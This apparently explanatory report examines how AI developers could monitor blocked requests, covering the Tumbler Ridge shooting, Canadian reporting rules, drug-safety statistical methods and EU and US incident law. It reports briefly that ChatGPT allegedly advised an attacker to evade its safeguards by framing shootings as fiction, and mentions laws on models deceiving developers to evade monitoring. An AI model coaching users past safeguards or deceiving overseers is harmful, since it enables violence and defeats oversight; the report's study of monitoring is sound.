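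Geist opposes a lower threshold, arguing that it would expose users to mistaken police investigations and encourage companies to monitor customers more closely. The same reasoning would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He thinks a company should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it, since anyone can see in hindsight that a report would have been better. He wants companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make, and governments to set uniform rules if those standards turn out to be too strict.

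Human review does the most to protect innocent users from a police visit, but it reduces privacy because strangers read what users wrote. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside companies' staff review millions of conversations without consent.

Fear of the police could also stop people from confiding in a chatbot. Most people who write about violent thoughts will never act on them, and some may have nobody else to tell. If they expect to be reported, they may say nothing or switch to a model that runs on their own computer. People planning attacks could do the same. If half of the 100 attackers in the example stopped writing about their plans, the filter would catch 45 instead of 90, and a stricter reporting rule could produce fewer warnings. It is hard to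 guess how many people would react this way.

On balance, the case supports relaxing the "imminent" requirement more than the "credible" one. Requiring credible evidence protects innocent users, but the main effect of requiring imminence is to rule out the warnings that leave the most time to act. A company that reports earlier could make a milder request, such as asking the police to check their records before visiting anyone.

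### The position in December 2026

In the letter, O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Fortune (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

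The federal government's response is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Under the first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available. This would give companies an option short of calling the police. Companies would also have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many notifications they made. These provisions are close to what Geist asked for, but they do not require a company to report anyone or even to have criteria. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the disclosure rule will encourage companies to hand over private chats that police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. The bill is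 still in committee, which will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

Seven families of people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and 30 people who were at the school followed on September 2. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit later that month. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT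 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument that it could not have known would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because staff had read the conversations.

The Canadian Press reports that on December 3, a federal judge in California ordered the attacker's chat logs to be released on December 8. OpenAI wanted them sealed, citing Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, among other reasons. The judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for the logs to be sealed. The release will exclude conversations about weapons and explosives.

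The logs may also show whether the model itself failed. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If so, a block log would omit that advice, as it would the answers about poisons and biological weapons that the Journal uncovered. The logs should also help outsiders judge whether the June 2025 conversations lacked a target, a means and a time, although outsiders will read them with a knowledge of the attack that the reviewers did not have.

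## A monitoring design drawn from drug safety

A developer that wants to search its block log has no agreed procedure to follow. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' complaints from 87 papers and three workshops held by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Workshop participants wanted standards for monitoring and said it was often unclear what to measure. One said it was unclear what anyone planned to do once monitoring found an anomaly. Because participants chose to attend, their views are better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

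Researchers have worked out several parts of a procedure, mostly by adapting methods from medicine.

### Testing reports as they arrive

A developer would want to check its log every week, but repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. If each week's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

Dai and colleagues avoid this with a sequential test, which an analyst can check after every report. The test flags a group when there is strong evidence that its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the reference population, meaning everyone who used the system. A higher β makes the test less likely to flag a group only because its members report more readily.

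The version that best balanced speed and reliability works like a series of bets that the next report will come from the group. The stake starts at 1, and each report multiplies it by

1 + λ(x − βμ)

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and μ is the group's share of the population. The bet size λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier reports. If the group's true share of reports is no higher than βμ, the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches *K* is then at most 1/*K*. With 29 groups and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is 29 / 0.1 = 290, however long the test runs.

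The invented toxin example shows how this test differs from the PRR. Model A handled 20% of all requests and had 40 of the 200 toxin blocks, which is also 20%. If β is 1.5 and λ stays at 1, each toxin block on model A multiplies the stake by 1.7, and each one on another model multiplies it by 0.7. The stake shrinks by an average of 10% per block, so the test would almost certainly raise no alarm, although the PRR was 4.75. For five models and a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold is a stake of 100. If model A's share of toxin blocks rose to 60%, the stake would typically reach that threshold after about 26 blocks.

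Testing many more combinations requires few additional blocks, because the stake grows exponentially. For 10,000 combinations, the threshold is 200,000, which the stake would reach after about 70 blocks.

Dai and colleagues ran the test on real US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18–29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12–17 on May 8, after 241. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. A faster version would have flagged the men on February 22, after 34 reports, but its guarantee against false alarms is only approximate.

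The researchers knew in advance which reaction and which groups to expect. They suggest that doctors' case studies from early 2021 could have pointed an analyst to myocarditis. That is plausible, but the analyst would still have had to choose the reaction before running the test. A developer would likewise need a person, or a program that clusters similar requests, to find a new kind of misuse before testing for it.

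The other example shows that results depend heavily on who reports. It uses real records of about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders refused a mortgage in 2019, but the reports are simulated. Harm meant being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Depending on who reported, the betting test needed an average of roughly 400 to 640 reports to raise its first alarm with β at 1.2, and 4,600 to 16,400 with β at 1.8. When the people with the worst finances were the most likely to report, alarms came sooner but flagged groups that had suffered less harm. In the worst case, the first group that the faster test flagged had, on average, only 5% more harm than the population as a whole.

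A filter that blocks many harmless requests would have a similar effect, because the test counts false alarms as evidence too. The basic test also assumes that reports are independent, so the developer should merge repeated requests first. The test would take longer to flag a little-used model than a popular one with the same relative excess.

### Separating harm from use

A count of harmful events can rise because a system has become more dangerous or because more people are using it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, distinguish these causes by estimating harm and exposure for two periods and comparing the trends. The analyst must first write a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. The analyst then assigns one of four labels based on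 the two trends.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

If the data are too poor to tell, the label is "unclassifiable".

Their worked example concerns chatbots and self-harm. They estimate that US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7, but their share fell from 60% to 33%, so the label is "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, the researchers gave this label a probability of 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

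Nearly all of this depends on figures from OpenAI, which stated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply that percentage to every chatbot in both years. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, so both harm totals are probably too high, although the decline may well be real. On the other hand, the simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by a failure rate. An error in the number of conversations would largely cancel out, which suggests that 59% is too cautious.

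News reports could not have replaced these estimates. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers found only one matching case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

A developer could replace most of the assumptions with its own counts. Its block log could also help with questions that Mengesha and colleagues could not classify, such as whether AI-assisted cyberattacks are becoming more harmful. That question was hard to classify partly because failed attacks go unreported, and a block log records some of them.

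### Testing what caused a problem

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying five practices from drug safety to AI in healthcare: evaluation after approval, case reports, standard terminology, tests of causation, and telling users about known problems. The paper argues for these practices but does not try them out.

The tests of causation are the most useful addition for block logs. Doctors may stop a drug to see whether a reaction goes away, then give it again to see whether the reaction returns. For AI, Balendran and colleagues suggest reproducing the error and then examining how each component contributed to it. Giving a patient the drug again can be dangerous, but rerunning a stored request in a sealed test environment takes few resources and is fairly safe, so the developer can do it many times.

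### The assembled design

The following design combines these proposals with the corrections that drug safety researchers use. "Tested" means someone has tried the element on AI traffic and published the results.

| Element | Status | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum record fields | Used in another field | Drug reports |
| Exposure counts | Tested | Anthropic's published block rates |
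| Random sample of passed traffic | Tested | Anthropic's check of its classifiers with Clio |
| Ratios calculated for each filter version | Used in another field | PRR and similar measures, with standard methods for combining tables |
| Sequential tests | Used in another field | Vaccine reports, in retrospect |
| Merging duplicates and removing floods | Used in another field | Drug databases |
| Human review with deadlines | Used in another field | EU rules on drug signals |
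| Publication of methods | Used in another field | Reporting guidelines for drug studies |
| Publication of null results | Untested | Proposed here for block logs |
| Pooled counts from several developers | Used in another field | The FDA's Sentinel system |
| All of these together | Untested | |

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. A developer that starts by calculating ratios and only begins recording the filter version a year later cannot separate the earlier blocks by version.

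### Records and exposure counts

Each entry needs enough information for an analyst to tell a change in users from a change in the system.

| Part of the record | Minimum fields |
|---|---|
| Event | Time, model version, product, tool, and task number for agents |
| Decision | What stopped the request or action, filter version, score, threshold, category, and whether the reply was full, partial or a refusal |
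| Trigger | Whether the text came from the user, a file, a web page or the model |
| Account | Coded account and end-user numbers, and a label for authorised testers |
| What followed | The user's or agent's next steps |
| Review | Whether the item fell within the filter's rules, whether it was concerning, and free text |

Balendran and colleagues warn that automatic logs often lack the context needed to reproduce an error. They recommend recording the sequence of events and any other systems involved.

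These fields are often stored in different places. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe had trouble with logs spread across distributed infrastructure. A filter, a model and a web browser may each keep separate records. Every layer should therefore store the same number for a given request, so that an analyst can join the records.

Developers should also keep the coded records longer than the conversation text. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, reports the European Commission's view that information about the lead-up to an incident is often lost or overwritten before the provider learns of the incident. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days could keep the coded fields for several years. Coded records still carry some privacy risk, because times and details of activity can help identify a person. Storing the week instead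 of the exact time in the long-term copy would reduce that risk and hardly affect the statistics.

To measure exposure, the developer should count requests, accounts and agent tasks for each model and product. It should also estimate how many requests concern each topic, using a random sample. If 4% of a sample of 100,000 requests concern chemistry (an invented figure), the true share is between about 3.9% and 4.1%, which is precise enough to serve as a denominator.

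### Samples and tests

The random sample of passed traffic is the part most likely to raise privacy objections, because it involves reading the conversations of people whom no filter flagged. A model can do most of the reading, and the few reviewers who check its work should see no account details and have every access logged. Customers who keep their own data could have their staff read the sample and return only the totals. Sampling would still intrude on some innocent users, but it is needed to find out what the filters miss.

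Rao and colleagues also found that cost deters organisations from monitoring. Having a model read a million conversations a week would cost about $25,000 a year at the rate Anthropic paid to run Clio in 2024. Adding human review would cost far more, since reading 3,000 conversations a week is full-time work for two people who read 300 a day each. A large developer can easily afford this, but a start-up with a few hundred blocks a month would do better to read them all without using statistics.

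Each week's analysis could then go as follows.

1. Set aside the blocks from authorised testers.
2. Merge repeated requests and apply the written rule for floods, keeping the results from before and after.
3. Calculate blocks per million requests for each filter version.
4. Calculate the ratios and update the sequential tests, starting new tests when the filter changes.
5. Send the signals to reviewers, along with individual blocks that are too serious to wait for a pattern.

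Before relying on this analysis, the developer should run it with planted test requests and record how long the signal from those requests takes to appear and how many false signals appear first.

### Review and publication

A trained reviewer should see an answer with workable instructions for a weapon within hours, as with a possible plan for violence. For a statistical signal, it seems reasonable to allow a week to check the underlying conversations and a month to find the cause. There is no evidence yet on which deadlines work best, so the developer should record how long each stage takes and adjust the deadlines accordingly. Each case also needs a named decision-maker.

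The developer should publish its methods, the changes to its filters, and the number of signals it investigated and dismissed. If it publishes only confirmed problems and reports none for a quarter, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated any signals.

Some of this information would help attackers. If a developer announced that its toxin filter now catches 76% of harmful requests instead of 90%, attackers would know to target it. The public version could group categories broadly, leave out thresholds, and report a weakness only after the developer has fixed it. An auditor or regulator should receive the full version immediately. Delaying publication is useful even though attackers can discover some weaknesses by probing, because probing takes time and may expose their accounts. The delay should have a fixed limit so that a company can't cite security as a reason never to publish anything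 embarrassing.

### Sentinel: sending the query to the data

Besides collecting reports, the FDA searches existing health records to answer specific questions about drugs, a method called active surveillance. It does this through the Sentinel Initiative, which it launched in 2008 after a law passed in 2007. According to the FDA, the full system has been running since February 2016. The records include people who took a drug without a bad reaction, so Sentinel has figures for how many people took it, which spontaneous reports lack.

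The records stay with the insurers and health systems that hold them. The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* describes the process. Each of these data partners converts its records into a common format. An operations centre writes a program to answer the FDA's question and sends it to the partners, who run it behind their own firewalls. They normally return only summary counts, and the centre usually does not tell the FDA which partner supplied which result.

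Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that the system covers about 138.7 million people whose records are still growing, and that more than 120 drug studies since 2016 have contributed to FDA actions or discussions. A study can contribute by finding no added risk, so that total doesn't show how often Sentinel discovered a problem first.

AI developers could pool counts in much the same way. Pooling would help most with misuse that is rare at each company. Suppose five developers each expect one block of a certain kind but see three (invented figures). For a single developer, the shrunken ratio is 2.3, with a lower 95% limit of 0.56, so there is no signal. The pooled data have 15 blocks against an expected five, which gives a ratio of 2.8 with a lower limit of 1.6, so there is a signal.

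The shared format would be harder to create than it was for Sentinel, because health records already use standard codes for diagnoses and drugs, whereas each AI developer has its own filters and categories. The query could instead include a classifier, which every developer would run on a random sample of its own traffic before returning the totals. These totals would be more comparable than block counts, although differences in how each product's users write could still affect them. The classifier would need strong protection, since anyone who obtained a copy could practise getting past it.

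Anonymity would also be weaker, because with only five developers, an analyst could probably identify the largest from its traffic alone. More seriously, AI developers would have a conflict of interest because they would be reporting on their own products, whereas an insurer has little reason to hide a reaction to another company's drug. Sentinel is therefore good evidence that the technical arrangement works, but not that AI companies would answer honestly. An auditor would have to check that each company ran the query on the right data.

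Joining also has fixed costs. *Distributed data processing for public health surveillance*, a 2006 paper on an earlier network with seven data providers, explains that each new provider required programming, installation and training, so the organisers focused on large medical groups. A few companies handle much of the traffic to the most capable models, so an AI network could start with them.

Summary counts would not show that one company refused a person's request and another answered it. Detecting this would require matching users across companies, which is a much greater intrusion. Such matching would be better reserved for serious investigations than built into routine monitoring.

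Sentinel can also be slow. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, a study of blood thinners that used data from five Sentinel partners, appeared in April 2026, more than two years after the researchers finished their analysis. A jailbreak can spread in days, so developers would need queries that run automatically every week.

### What the law requires

None of the main reporting laws in the EU, California or New York requires developers to report blocked attempts as a matter of routine.

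| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most urgent cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2–15 days under the Code |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
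| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier AI developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, a breach of fundamental rights, or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. A request that a filter blocks has no such result. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report these incidents as partly an early warning system. Reporting can warn of a wider pattern, but only after at least one serious incident has occurred.

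Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. To preserve similar evidence, a developer that replaces its filter after an incident should keep a working copy of the old one. The article also allows an incomplete first report, which makes short deadlines more realistic.

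The Code of Practice describes one way to comply with the Act for the largest general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Code, an incident report covers the timeline, the harm, the model's role and the root cause. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

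The Code comes closer than the Act to covering block logs. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for reports of serious incidents to include data on near misses that appear to be connected to the incident. A company that had blocked 500 similar requests before one succeeded would have reason to mention them, but it would have nothing to report if all 501 had failed.

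The EU also requires monitoring that need not lead to a report. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and the Code has a similar measure for general-purpose models. A block log would be an obvious source of this data, though Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither text specifies how to analyse it. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to issue guidance and a template for Article 72 plans, according to *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*. The Commission could use the template to ask for filter versions, exposure counts and a sample of passed traffic.

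The two American laws are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as covering only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of companies. California's definition includes one kind of event that need not cause injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A user's blocked request could not meet this definition, though an agent's blocked action could in an extreme case.

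A law that required a report for every block would be a mistake. Claude Fable 5's launch alone would have produced more reports about schoolwork than a regulator could handle. Periodic totals would be far more useful, but companies might block less so that they have less to report. Rao and colleagues record related worries among practitioners, who said that organisations have little incentive to report incidents and that a measure can lose its value once people have a reason to influence it.

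Companies should therefore report their estimate of all harmful requests, including those the filter missed. In the invented week with 1,111 harmful requests, the filter blocked 1,000 and passed 111. If the developer loosened the filter so that it blocked only 600, it would pass 511. The total would stay at 1,111, but the filter's reported sensitivity would fall from 90% to 54%, so blocking less would make the company look worse.

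A company could still make its figures look better by narrowing its definition of harm or searching the traffic it didn't block less carefully. The regulator should set the definition and the sample size, and have an outside tester send known harmful requests through ordinary accounts. If the company reports a sensitivity of 90% but blocks only half of the tester's requests, the regulator should find out whether those requests were unusually hard to detect before trusting the company's totals.
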